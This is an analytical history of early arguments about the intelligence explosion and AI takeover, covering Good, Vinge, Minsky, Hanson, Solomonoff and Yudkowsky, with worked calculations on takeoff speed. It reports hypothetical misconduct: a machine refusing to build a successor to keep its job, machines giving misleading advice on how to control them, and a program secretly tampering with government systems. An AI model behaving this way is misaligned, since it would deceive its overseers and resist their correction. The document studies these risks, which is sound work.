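Samuel's point that machines have no will counts against Wiener's example of the clever Greek slave, but not against the bottle factory, where a program with no will ruins the owner by following his instructions. If anything, Samuel's premise supports Wiener here, since a machine that faithfully carries out its programmer's stated intentions will also carry out the mistakes in them.

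Another reply to Wiener, which Samuel did not press, is that the argument applies only to machines that people cannot interrupt, and people have some say in whether to build such machines. The owner of the bottle factory had six months to look inside the warehouse, and a monthly stock count would have helped him more than a perfect statement of his goals. Ordinary supervision may be enough where an action is slow or reversible. The difficult cases are those where people want the machine for its speed. The obvious example is nuclear war, which was why the governments in *Colossus* gave up control.

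Samuel also allowed a possible exception for the large networks of artificial neurons, with more or less random connections, that some researchers hoped to build. Nobody would know the connections, so nobody could predict exactly what such a network would do, and it might be dangerous. Samuel thought the networks of his day were far too small to threaten anyone, but he conceded that practical machines of this type would need closer study than he or Wiener had been able to give them. Good was already interested in such networks.

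Wiener ended by arguing that scientific developments take so long to unfold that a single researcher sees only a small part of the process and cannot be sure the work serves the ends he cares about. He said we cannot always justify the "naive assumption" that "the faster we rush ahead" to use new powers, the better. He asked scientists to imagine where those powers might lead, but proposed no rule or institution to slow anyone down.

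### Good's explosion, 1958 to 1962

Irving John (Jack) Good was a statistician who had worked with Turing at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime code-breaking centre. The film-maker James Barrat writes in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an extract from his book, that Good and Turing played chess there and talked about intelligent machines. In December 1958 Good lectured at an IBM laboratory about the perceptron, a simple neural network that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had designed to learn to tell shapes apart. He spent most of the lecture on neurons, but in the last two paragraphs he set out nearly the whole problem that later writers would argue about.

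In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) supposed that somebody had built a good enough machine, perhaps for 100 million dollars. Its owners could set it to design a better one, and at that point an "explosion" would clearly occur. Machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, and people would no longer need to work. The result could be "a Utopia" or "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled the problem, so the important thing would be "to give them the aim of serving human beings". Good did not explain how to do that or consider whether that aim would be sufficient, although the humanoids in Williamson's "With Folded Hands" had a very similar one.

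Good also made an early argument about takeoff. Borrowing a term from nuclear physics, he suggested that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was close to a "critical size". The world would then go very quickly from having no very good machine to having many exceedingly good ones. He therefore valued work on programs for ordinary computers, which could be useful sooner. This work would "lengthen the transition period" and give people a chance to adapt.

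The case for a slow takeoff already appears in a lecture from 1958, but the reasoning is flawed. Useful early programs lengthen the transition only by making it begin sooner. They don't delay its end, and may bring it closer by attracting money. Good more or less admitted this in 1965, when he predicted that the achievements of people working closely with computers by about 1980 would encourage large grants for further development.

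Good predicted that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5, which puts it between about 1972 and 1988. This assumed that someone would manage it within a century, which he considered more likely than not.

Good described how the explosion would come about in more detail in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, his chapter in *The Scientist Speculates*, a 1962 anthology that he edited. Evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but only the last million of those years involved human beings, so he thought the main difficulty would be to build something with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the cost, one could then probably build the equivalent of a baby, and for a small percentage more, a baby Newton. Its makers would educate it, teach it how it worked, and ask it to design a larger and more economical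 machine. Science would then develop explosively, by which he meant far faster than ever before.

The crucial assumption is that an exceptionally intelligent machine would cost little more than one of ordinary intelligence. Good raised one reason for doubt in a note, where he wondered whether a brain with more than a certain number of neurons might be impossible to organise, as a company or a country can become too large to run. That would explain why people are not much more intelligent than they are. He preferred simpler explanations that would not limit a machine, such as the difficulty of balancing a bigger head on a human body. He thought it "odds on" that machine intelligence has no such ceiling, and suggested that if it did, people might breed human geniuses to attack the problem.

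Barrat writes that the idea of the intelligence explosion was born with Good's talks of 1962, but the earlier IBM lecture already contained it. The 1962 chapter cites a remark Good published in a statistical journal in 1951, the year of Turing's broadcasts, for its phrase about explosive development.

The chapter is optimistic about politics. Good expected the machines to cause unemployment and, by eliminating disease, overpopulation, but he thought that "properly 'motivated'" machines could suggest remedies. He answered the objection that machines cannot have motives, since they feel neither pleasure nor pain, by saying that a homing missile behaves as if it had one. He wanted there eventually to be a single great machine under United Nations control, because several might come into conflict. He supposed that if America and Russia built the first two, the machines would meet at a "summit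 conference", perhaps by satellite, and decide to join together. "This is a possible route to world government," he wrote. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

The two computers in *Colossus* also join forces, but with very different results. Good's version ends happily because he assumed, without giving a reason, that machines which agreed with each other would also agree with people. His own 1958 lecture suggests that the outcome would depend on the aims each side had given its machine.

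### The docile machine

Good put these ideas into their best-known form in 1965, when *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* defined such a machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design still better ones, and there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good found it curious that people so rarely made this point outside science fiction, and wrote that science fiction is sometimes worth taking seriously.

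"Unquestionably" is too strong. By definition, the machine can design something better than people could, but that does not rule out the shrinking gains that Chalmers later described. Good also had to explain why anyone would build such a machine. B. V. Bowden, a computer scientist, had said on British television that building a machine as intelligent as a man was pointless, since it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of only average intelligence would be a waste of money, but he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the price. He gave no more support for that figure than for his claim about the cheap baby Newton.

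In 1958 Good had wanted people to give the machines their aims. His later docility condition relied on the machine to explain how to control it. This is odd, because a machine that gives honest advice on the subject is already under control in the way that matters most. A machine that wasn't docile could give bad advice, and its makers would have no independent way to check it. Good's condition therefore requires that the control problem not arise with the first machine, but it doesn't explain how to solve it.

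The problem could also arise later. Good mentioned a story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. He replied that this would be no great obstacle, since the machine "could gradually improve itself out of all recognition" instead. But if a machine changes that much, its makers can hardly count on it to stay docile. Good also wrote that later machines will all have ultraintelligent designers, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" Vinge later criticised him for stopping short of the most disturbing consequences of his argument.

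Good thought the first machine would probably contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", and that its instructors would train it like a child, with positive and negative reinforcement. This bears on the dispute between Samuel and Wiener, because Samuel had made an exception for this kind of machine. Its makers would choose a learning procedure and some settings, and it would learn its behaviour from experience.

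### The argument for haste

Good's paper introducing the intelligence explosion opens with an argument for haste: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." People who quote his paragraph on the explosion usually leave this sentence out.

Good gave no argument for the sentence when he wrote it. Barrat connects it with the Cold War and with Good's own life. Good was a Jew whose father had left Poland to escape pogroms, and he had seen computing machines help defeat the Nazis, so he may well have hoped that a better machine would rescue humanity again. In the paper, Good wrote that ultraintelligent machines would create social problems but might also be able to solve them, along with those that "microbes and men" had already created.

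Good tried to estimate the value of an ultraintelligent machine. He started with a writer named Carter's estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world, and used that sum as a unit, the "keynes". Because the machine would give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely, Good thought a million keynes might not be an extravagant price. Simulating all the neurons of a human brain at ten dollars each would cost perhaps $100 billion. He doubted that anybody would provide more than a thousandth of a keynes, then about $280 million, which was less than a three-hundredth of the cost.

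How likely would success have to be to justify spending a millikeynes? The stake is 0.001 keynes and the prize is 1,000,000 keynes. The bet breaks even when the chance of success, multiplied by the prize, equals the stake:

chance of success = 0.001 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.000000001

This is 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion. An online transcription of the paper gives Good's own figure as "108", with a note to check the superscript. That figure cannot be right, because no probability is greater than 1. If the transcriber lost a minus sign and Good wrote 10⁻⁸, he required a probability of one in 100 million, at which the expected return would be ten times the stake. Almost any serious project would meet either threshold.

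But the sum only works if the prize is really a prize. In the same sentence in which he valued the machine at a megakeynes, Good remarked that "the sign is uncertain". A few lines later he named the opposite possibility, "that the human race will become redundant". If the value may be negative, everything changes. Suppose that a machine, once built, turns out well with probability *q* and badly with probability 1 − *q*, and that a bad outcome costs as much as a good one gains. The average value of success is then (2*q* − 1) megakeynes:

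| Chance that the machine turns out well | Average value of success | Chance of success needed to justify a millikeynes |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000,000 keynes | 1 in a billion |
| 51% | 20,000 keynes | 1 in 20 million |
| 50% | nothing | no chance is high enough |
| 49% | −20,000 keynes | no chance is high enough |

In the last row, better odds of success make the project worse. The table also favors the project by treating the good and bad outcomes as equally large. If extinction were ten times as bad as the good outcome is good, the machine would have to turn out well about 91 percent of the time before the project was worth anything. Counting in megakeynes was meant to show the size of the prize, but that size doesn't help the case because it multiplies the possible loss as well as the possible gain. The case depends on *q*, the chance of building a machine that people can live with,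 and Good offered only the hope that the machine would be docile.

Good's opening sentence could justify building the machine early. If humanity will die out without the machine, then a bad machine destroys little that people would otherwise have kept, and even a poor gamble is worth taking. A sick man may reasonably accept an operation that would be mad for a healthy one, though even he might wait for a better surgeon. The case for haste therefore depends on how likely humanity was, in 1965, to die out without the machine, which Good did not examine. He would also have had to compare the danger of each year's delay with what people could learn in that year about making the machine safe.

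### From survival to extinction

Five years later, in *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), Good gave more thought to precautions. He still expected an ultraintelligent machine within a few decades, but he emphasised its dangers as well as its promise and proposed that somebody start an association to deal with the dangers. He also discussed a scheme for "press-button peace", in which computers would help countries to cooperate. He hoped that people would have "thoroughly discussed" the implications and the safeguards by 1980.

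Good's proposal seems to have attracted little notice, and nobody founded the kind of organisation he had in mind for at least another two decades. The machine did not arrive in 1978, which gave people more time to prepare, but they made almost no use of it. Forecasts that prove too early probably make a subject easier to ignore, though there is no way to know how much that mattered here.

In 1998 the IEEE Computer Society gave Good, then in his eighties, its Computer Pioneer Award and asked him for a biography. He wrote a playful one in the third person, but no one read it aloud at the ceremony. Barrat learned of it after Good's death from Leslie Pendleton, Good's assistant and friend for about thirty years, who gave him a copy. In it Good quoted the opening sentence of his 1965 paper, noted that he had written it during the Cold War, and said he "now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced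 by 'extinction.'" He wrote that international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over, and that he thinks "we are lemmings."

Barrat had counted Good among the optimists and describes the note as a U-turn. Good's earlier texts make it look less abrupt. He had written about "extermination" in the 1958 lecture, and in 1965 he could not say whether the machine's value would be positive or negative. He had known about the danger all along, but his estimate of how things would probably go had changed. The note is limited evidence, since it is only a few sentences without an argument and he wrote only that he "suspects". He does give a reason, though, which concerns rivalry between powers rather than a new discovery about machines. In 1962 he had expected two rival powers to build two machines, which would settle the rivalry by joining together. By 1998 he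 expected the rivalry to keep anyone from stopping.

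## Vernor Vinge's fiction and his 1993 paper

Good had complained in 1965 that people rarely discussed the consequences of an ultraintelligent machine outside science fiction. Vernor Vinge (1944–2024) wrote science fiction and also taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University. A story he could not sell led him to the idea of the Singularity.

### A story nobody could write

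In 1966 Vinge published "Bookworm, Run!", about a chimpanzee in a secret government laboratory. A computer has raised the chimpanzee's intelligence to the human level, and the animal mostly wants to read. Vinge never wrote the important sequel, about the first human to get the same treatment, but he once tried a similar story and sent it to John W. Campbell, who had written "The Machine" and was by then a magazine editor. Campbell replied, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge told the anecdote in a note quoted on *Vinge law*, an online reference page. He concluded that writers should keep superhuman characters offstage, or show them as children or in disguise.

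A character's clever ideas have to come from the author. A writer can spend a month on a remark that the character makes in a second, or arrange the plot so that a wild guess turns out to be right. These tricks can make a character seem quicker than the author, but they can't supply ideas that no human would have. When Vinge extrapolated technology in a straightforward way, he felt "precipitated over an abyss". The limits of fiction are poor evidence of what engineers can build, so he needed a separate reason to expect superhuman minds, and he found it in the growth of computer power.

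In *True Names* (Vinge, 1981), hackers meet in a shared virtual world, pose as warlocks and hide their real names from one another and from the government. Federal agents identify one of them, a novelist called Roger Pollack, and force him to hunt for the Mailman, a mysterious figure who takes a day or two to answer every message. For thirty years the government has been moving its decision rules from legal texts into programs that allocate resources, suggest legislation and outline military strategy. Somebody has been changing those programs, and officials noticed only because a few departments of the Federal Screw Standards Commission still kept their main records on paper. About thirty percent of the programs they can check show tampering, and they have no way to check the rest.

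The Mailman turns out to be a program. Government researchers designed it to protect computer systems and to grow in power, and someone left a copy running after the project ended. It answers slowly because the available hardware can't imitate a person at normal speed. Wiener had worried about machines that act faster than people can follow, but Vinge's slow machine gains influence because people have stopped reading the rules they live under. Abbate writes in *True Risks?* that the novella inspired a generation of computer scientists to think about life online in new ways.

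Vinge later recalled that he first used the term "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. In January 1983 he published the idea in a short column in *Omni* magazine. He wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that the world would then "pass far beyond our understanding". He compared the transition to the centre of a black hole. He was still partly describing a problem for writers. To set a story in an intelligible world more than a century ahead, he argued, an author now needed a nuclear war in between to hold back progress.

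His later novels avoid the problem in other ways. In *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), the characters use a device that stops time to skip past the twenty-third century, and emerge to find everyone else gone. Some believe that humanity became something greater, and others that an enemy or a war destroyed it, but the evidence left behind does not settle the question. In *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), a law of nature limits intelligence in most of the galaxy, so Vinge can keep characters with human-level intelligence in one region and godlike minds in another. Human scientists working near the godlike region unknowingly set off the Blight, which SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor* describes as a "galaxy-destroying entity".

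### Minsky's afterword

A 1984 edition of *True Names* included *Afterword to Vernor Vinge's novel, True Names* by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky (1984). The novel's warlocks control the network through symbols and spells without understanding what happens underneath, and Minsky thought people already deal with cars, and with their own minds, in much the same way. He expected programming to work this way too, with people expressing their intentions through gestures and examples while "intention-understanding programs" wrote the code.

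Minsky saw serious risks in this convenience. People who let a servant choose how to reach a goal risk accidents, and the risk grows with the range of methods the servant may use. They may not learn that the servant has misinterpreted their goals until it is too late. His examples were Faust, the sorcerer's apprentice and "The Monkey's Paw", which Wiener had also used.

Minsky argued that programmers also deceive themselves when they think they know what they want and merely can't express it clearly. This belief assumes a single inner self with pure and definite wishes, and "we simply aren't made that way". If he is right, it is harder to follow Wiener's rule that people should be sure of the purpose they give a machine. Careful wording can't be enough, because there may be no finished purpose to put into words.

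Minsky wrote that the ultimate risk would come when people designed programs that could make themselves more and more powerful. People would do this for the power, but also to avoid the effort of working out what they want. He suggested that someone offered three wishes by a genie would use the first to ask what to wish for. With machines this powerful, he warned, "the slightest accident of careless design" would be enough for them "to place their goals ahead of ours".

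He supported this with four stories, some of which fit better than others. Williamson's humanoids follow the goal their inventor gave them, so they illustrate a badly chosen instruction more than a machine with its own aims. In Minsky's description, HAL decides that people cannot properly appreciate the mission they have assigned to it, although in Clarke's novel HAL breaks down because its orders conflict. The computer in *Colossus* fits better, and the Mailman fits best, since its makers built it to grow and then lost track of it.

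Minsky did not argue for the word "slightest". An engineer might reply that most design errors make a machine fail rather than work well towards the wrong end. But a program that improves itself may be an exception, because it would have a reason to repair faults that got in its way and no obvious reason to repair its goal. If so, repeated self-improvement would fix the faults that had kept the machine harmless, while leaving its dangerous goal in place.

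Minsky, a founder of AI, described the danger clearly, but he did so at the back of a science fiction book. He then turned to consciousness and the self without proposing a safeguard.

### The paper for NASA

In March 1993 Vinge presented *The Coming Technological Singularity* at a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that "shortly after, the human era will be ended."

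He described four ways this could happen:

- Researchers might build computers that are "awake" and more intelligent than people.
- A large computer network, together with its users, might "wake up" as a superhuman entity.
- The connection between people and computers might become so close that the users count as superhuman.
- Biologists might find ways to improve the human brain.

Vinge saw the number of routes as another reason for confidence. Having several routes makes success much more likely if they can fail independently, but he wrote that the first three depend largely on better computer hardware. In notes from 2003, included in *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013), he added that the biological route also depends on hardware, though indirectly. A long halt in hardware progress could therefore delay all four.

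The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been predicting the event "within thirty years" for three decades. Vinge therefore gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. In 2003 he still thought this range reasonable.

Vinge's own evidence suggests a wider range of dates. At a 1992 workshop he cites, a minority of participants believed that the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain. Others suspected that single neurons do far more than people generally assume, in which case computers might fall short by a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, the hardware would match the brain after about 15 years on the first estimate and about 50 on the second, or in about 2007 and 2042. The later date is well outside Vinge's range. He also expected the software to take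 many false starts, so thinking machines would arrive only after the hardware had passed the brain.

By 2003 Vinge believed his 1993 paper had missed the strongest argument against a Singularity, which was that people might never learn to organise such powerful hardware. He summed up this possibility in a half-joking law he had first suggested in 1998, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", which says that software's abilities grow only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. Each thousandfold improvement in hardware would add the same fixed amount to those abilities, so exponential progress in chips would produce only steady progress in what computers could do.

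Vinge expected a superhuman mind, if one appeared, to set off a runaway increase in intelligence. Animals adapt only as fast as natural selection allows, but people can solve many problems thousands of times faster by trying out possibilities in their heads. Machines that ran such simulations even faster would have a similar advantage over people, and could use it to create more intelligent successors in less and less time.

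Vinge thought the event that set off the Singularity would probably surprise even the researchers responsible. He imagined them protesting that all their earlier models had been "catatonic" and that they were "just tweaking some parameters". There would be earlier signs, such as automation reaching higher-level jobs, but nobody could tell from them which experiment was the dangerous one. If he was right, nobody could safely put off preparing until the decisive experiment, because nobody would recognise it. This argument depends on there being a threshold at which a small change in design produces a very large change in ability. Good had guessed at something similar with his "critical size", and Vinge had no more evidence for it than Good did.

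Vinge wrote that "the physical extinction of the human race is one possibility" after the Singularity. He thought there might be worse ones, and asked readers to consider how people treat animals. A superhuman civilisation might still have uses for minds of human ability, and might build some so devoted to a single task that people today would consider them insane. He also cited a rule he attributed to Good: "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." Vinge liked the rule but admitted it was hard to say what a superior being would gain by following it.

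### Whether a ban would be useless

"But if the technological Singularity can happen, it will," Vinge wrote. He argued that work toward it would continue even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it". He thought every advance in automation brings such a large economic, military or even artistic advantage that laws or customs against such advances, like the law in *Dune*, only ensure that "someone else will get them first".

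Vinge's argument that competition would keep the race going is convincing for ordinary automation, where a company that refuses a useful machine loses business to one that buys it. It is less convincing for the last step, because if the machine would end the human era, whoever builds it first loses along with everyone else. Governments in deadly fear of that outcome would understand this, and each would have good reason to hold back as long as it expected the others to do the same. The race would continue if some government thought it could win and survive, or suspected that a rival thought so. That may well happen, but the argument then depends on governments disagreeing about the danger, and Vinge claimed that the race would go on even if they all agreed.

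His point about the surprising trigger better supports his conclusion. If nobody can tell which advance will be the trigger, every step looks like one more profitable improvement, and a ban sure to cover the dangerous step would also have to cover a great deal of harmless automation. This changes the reason for his conclusion, because the difficulty would then come partly from ignorance about where the danger begins, which research might reduce.

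Vinge also ignored the value of delay. Suppose that the first superhuman machine would cost $10 billion at today's prices, so that only a few organisations could pay for it and others might notice them trying. If the cost of computing halves every eighteen months, the same project would cost about $10 million after 15 years and about $10,000 after 30. Almost anyone could afford it by then, so a ban would probably fail in the end, as Vinge expected. But it might provide a decade or two to learn how to give machines acceptable aims, and those years would be very valuable if that work is slow. A ban could also do harm if only careful builders obeyed it and careless ones were close behind. Vinge did not discuss who the "someone else" might be or how far behind they were, though the value of a ban depends on both.

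### Starting the avalanche

Vinge argued that nobody can prevent the Singularity, but he also wrote that "we are the initiators". He compared it to an avalanche, which small things can start. He thought people were free to set the initial conditions so that events turned out less badly, though he admitted that the right nudge might not be obvious.

People can believe that an event is inevitable and still hope to influence how it happens. But the competition that defeats a ban could also defeat milder efforts to steer development. Vinge doubted that people could confine a machine that thought a million times faster than its keepers, or make it safe with built-in rules, since rules strict enough to work would leave it less capable than unrestricted rivals. By the same reasoning, a safer path will attract builders only if it puts them at little disadvantage or gives them some advantage.

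The path Vinge preferred, using computers to make people more capable, largely meets this condition. He called it intelligence amplification. He proposed that chess tournaments admit teams of people and computers, that engineers develop portable access to networks, and that groups use software to work together as a kind of combined organism. Companies were already paying for some of this. He also considered direct links to the brain. A link carrying even 100 bits per second would greatly help some stroke patients. A connection through the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second, but it would require extraordinarily precise electrodes. He expected amplification to be much easier than building a mind from nothing, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems. Years later he told the science fiction magazine Lightspeed that this path was "in many ways" the most attractive,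 and that it was the subject of the first story he sold.

Vinge had hoped to find that amplifying human intelligence was clearly safer, but he could not conclude that it was. A reviewer pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Humans evolved to treat competition as deadly, and Vinge thought a mind built from scratch might be more benign than one based on "fang and talon". This is a serious objection to the hope that enhanced people would be safe because they start with human values, since those values include a strong desire to defeat rivals. That desire also makes the race Vinge described so hard to stop.

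In the 2003 notes, Vinge wrote that foresight might make a difference only if the takeoff was slow, or "soft", lasting decades or perhaps more than a century. The worst case he could imagine was a "hard" takeoff, over in a few hundred hours, during an arms race in which two countries took enormous chances in the final hours of their rival projects. In the 1993 paper, he thought bans were useless because of rivalry. In the 2003 scenario, rivalry leads to the disaster he feared most, which gives rivals a strong reason to seek an agreement, however hard it may be to enforce.

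### Hanson's discussion of 1998

The economist Robin Hanson complained in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that conversations about the Singularity ranged too widely for anyone to examine it critically. In 1998, he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's concept. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied to each of them. Good and Minsky were invited but did not comment. An open debate followed from 6 to 20 September on the mailing list of the Extropians, a movement of technological optimists.

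Critics most often objected to Vinge's remark, in a 1995 interview with *Wired*, that things would be "completely unknowable" after the Singularity. Hanson rejected the comparison between people facing superhuman minds and goldfish facing people. He argued that goldfish fail to understand us because they seem incapable of abstract thought, whereas people can reason about many kinds of minds, including ones more capable than their own. Nick Bostrom objected that complete ignorance would make preparation pointless. He thought people could predict a good deal about what a superintelligence would do from its builders' values, unless the builders made a serious mistake. The physicist Michael Nielsen argued that even a dominant AI would face limits that people can already study, such as problems that computer scientists have proved no computer can solve efficiently.

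Vinge retreated to the milder claim that progress would become less understandable than before. He said he still felt drawn to the stronger version, but now found it plausible that the conscious part of a superhuman mind would resemble a human being with extraordinarily good intuition. He added that if the takeoff was soft, speculating about such minds would be "a matter of life and death". Hanson replied that Vinge had mostly satisfied him on this point, and turned to the question of speed.

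Hanson doubted that smarter designers would make progress accelerate without limit, because they would make the easiest improvements first and the remaining ones would be harder. Computers had already made engineers more capable, yet chips went on improving at about the same rate because the design work had become harder too. A single increase in intelligence might therefore raise output once without a lasting rise in the growth rate. Max More, a philosopher and leading Extropian, expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". People already have human-level intelligence and have not managed to raise it much, so he saw no reason why a human-level machine should immediately raise its own. He argued that even a superintelligence would need money, experiments and the cooperation of slower people and organisations.

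Vinge expected rapid change because machines can run simulations faster than brains can. Hanson answered that computers had become enormously faster over the previous century without a comparable rise in economic growth. Hal Finney, a programmer on the list, suggested that computers had so far done too little of the world's total thinking for the effect to show. That is a reasonable reply, but it means the evidence available in 1998 could not settle the question.

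Vinge hoped for a soft takeoff, which he said would be "ever so much safer." But when he ranked the possibilities by likelihood for the list, he put a very hard takeoff, one of the most dangerous outcomes, first. Second was a future without a Singularity because people had failed to master complex software. Intelligence amplification, the path he preferred, was third.

In his reply to More, Vinge also suggested watching programmers' methods for signs of a Singularity. If they continued to build large systems by ordinary, predictable engineering, he would bet against one. If they got results from the most powerful hardware with less predictable methods that resembled biology, he would take that as a strong clue that a Singularity was coming.

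Yudkowsky, then a teenager, argued that the Singularity was both good and close to inevitable. Vinge found this appealing, but remarked that many successful ideologies had combined the same two claims, whether or not they were true. His warning also applies to the claim in his own paper that the Singularity was coming whatever people did.

In the end, Hanson conceded that his attempt at a focused debate had failed. Vinge's concept seemed to him to mean little more than "big changes will come when we get superhumans", and he complained that Vinge would not defend his dramatic opinions about timing. The complaint was largely fair, because Vinge had used analogies to argue that the change would be fast and had never offered a model others could check.

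## Equations for runaway growth, from 1985

*The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) estimated how soon machines would do the work of computer scientists, and gave equations for what would happen to progress once they did. Ray Solomonoff, who worked on the theory of how machines could learn from evidence, published the paper in a management journal. Vinge never offered a model of this kind, but Solomonoff's had been in print for thirteen years by the time of Hanson's 1998 debate.

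### Solomonoff's loop

Solomonoff's first milestone was the 1956 summer meeting at Dartmouth College, where the modern phase of AI research began. The second would be a general theory of problem solving, broad enough to cover what people call creative or insightful thinking. He thought this could take anywhere from one to fifty years and considered it the main bottleneck. Five or ten years after that, he expected machines that could read almost any English text and usefully work on improving themselves. A few years later, a machine would roughly match a human in fields such as mathematics and science. He knew that self-improvement was hard. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had failed to get their General Problem Solver to improve its own methods, and Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko could not devise good rules of thumb for itself.

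Solomonoff's last two milestones were a machine with the capacity of the entire computer science community and one with many times that capacity. The first human-level machine would cost a lot to train but little to copy. He thought at most several thousand people were responsible for the advances in computing, so ten thousand copies would come close to matching them all.

At the time, the amount of computing power a dollar could buy doubled about every four years. Solomonoff assumed that this pace depended on the number of researchers, so that twice as many researchers would need only two years. Let *c* be the size of the research community, counting people and machines together, and let *x* be the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. Then:

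d*c*/d*t* = *R* × *x*

d(ln *x*)/d*t* = 0.1733 × *c*

d*c*/d*t* is the yearly rate at which *c* rises. In the first equation, the community grows faster when computing is cheaper, and *R* is yearly spending. If *R* is 0.1, a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to a tenth of the human community. In the second equation, the percentage growth of *x* is proportional to the number of researchers, and the constant 0.1733 makes *x* double every four years when *c* is 1. Cheaper computing therefore adds researchers, who lower its price further.

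For any positive *R*, the community becomes infinite at a definite date. Solomonoff gave 4.62 years for *R* = 1, 11.11 years for *R* = 0.1 and 21.51 years for *R* = 0.01. (The equations actually give about a tenth of a year less in each case, which makes no practical difference.) Cutting the spending to a hundredth delays the infinity by a factor of less than five. With *R* = 0.1, the path looks like this:

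| Years from the start | Size of the research community | Computing power per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5.3 | 2 | 3.6 |
| 9.8 | 10 | 87 |
| 10.9 | 100 | about 8,700 |
| 11.0 | no finite value | no finite value |

Nearly half the time passes before the community doubles, and most of the growth comes in the last year. People watching early on would see little to alarm them.

Solomonoff guessed that hardware equal to a human brain cost $10 million in 1985, so ten thousand such machines would cost $100 billion. After forty years of falling prices they would cost $100 million, and spending $10 million a year would then give *R* = 0.1. On these figures the process would start in about 2025 and reach infinity in about 2036. He thought it "very likely" that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in those eleven years, but he didn't believe in the infinity, which in science usually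 means that the equations no longer apply.

That seems too confident. In Solomonoff's equations, the community can grow a hundredfold only if computing becomes about 8,700 times cheaper, and nearly all of that improvement comes in the final year. Solomonoff admitted that such progress would need technologies nobody had yet discovered. It would also need factories that could produce each new technology within weeks, and the equations leave out the time it takes to build a factory.

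Solomonoff then imagined living alongside a scientific community a hundred times its existing size. The previous hundred years had brought relativity, cars, aeroplanes, quantum mechanics, fusion bombs, lasers and computers, and any one of these might take a person years to understand. "Suppose that they had all been presented to mankind in a single year!" he wrote. Even with many years to think about nuclear energy, people had, in his view, used it poorly.

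He hoped the machines would help by explaining each new technology and predicting its social effects. He thought people would be foolish to use a technology that the machines could not explain to them. He also warned that publishing a prediction can make it false, and that the way a question is asked can unintentionally bias the answer. But he did not consider that the machines might have aims of their own and give misleading answers, so his paper supports the claims about speed and lead time but not the claim about unsafe aims. He also did not explain how a country could keep to his rule about unexplained technology if a rival ignored it.

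### Four years to infinity

In Solomonoff's model, progress speeds up because there are more researchers. Yudkowsky, who in 1996 wanted to hasten the Singularity, used less mathematics to argue that progress becomes infinite as the same researchers get faster. Chalmers quotes this argument from Yudkowsky's essay "Staring at the Singularity" and calls the result a "speed explosion" to distinguish it from an intelligence explosion.

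Suppose that computing speed doubles after every two years of research work. Once machines of human ability take over the research, the first doubling takes them two years. They then run twice as fast, so they do the next two years' work in one year, and the two years' work after that in six months. The total time is:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

The terms after the first add up to half of the total, *S*, so *S* = 2 + *S*/2 and *S* = 4. This means infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

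Yudkowsky put the argument to the Extropians in November 1996. Hanson objected that computer power is not the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky needed a better argument for a doubling every two *subjective* years, meaning years as the faster machines would experience them. Lorrey (1996) quoted both objections in a reply, *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*, and his only correction was that computing power doubled every 18 months. With that figure, the infinity would arrive after three years instead of four.

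Hanson's second objection is much more damaging. If chip design gets harder as chips improve, as he argued in 1998, each doubling takes more work than the one before. The outcome depends on how much more:

| Work needed for each doubling, compared with the last | Time the doublings take | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 2 years, 1 year, 6 months … | Infinity after 4 years |
| 1.5 times as much | 2 years, 18 months, 13.5 months … | Infinity after 8 years |
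| Twice as much | 2 years every time | Steady exponential growth |
| 3 times as much | 2 years, 3 years, 4.5 years … | Growth slows down |

Yudkowsky assumed the first row without showing it was right. If the work doubles each time, the machines' extra speed only keeps progress at the old rate. According to Chalmers, Yudkowsky's essay used hardware trends to predict a singularity by 2021, and Yudkowsky later marked the essay obsolete and stopped endorsing the argument.

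Chalmers also describes a combined case in which each generation of machines is twice as fast and 10 percent more intelligent than the last. Speed and intelligence both become infinite within four years. After ten generations, the machines would be about 1,000 times as fast but only 2.6 times as intelligent, so for most of the four years this is mainly a speed explosion. Hanson's first objection concerns whether speed alone could produce superintelligence.

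### One equation, several kinds of growth

Recent work often puts such loops into a single equation:

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*r*

*A* is some measure of AI capability, *k* sets the initial pace, and the exponent *r* determines how strongly present capability affects further progress. When *A* doubles, the rate at which it rises doubles if *r* is 1 and quadruples if *r* is 2. Every column of the table uses *k* = 0.1 and starts at *A* = 1, so *A* initially rises at a rate of 0.1 a year.

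| Years | *r* = ½ | *r* = 1 | *r* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 100 |
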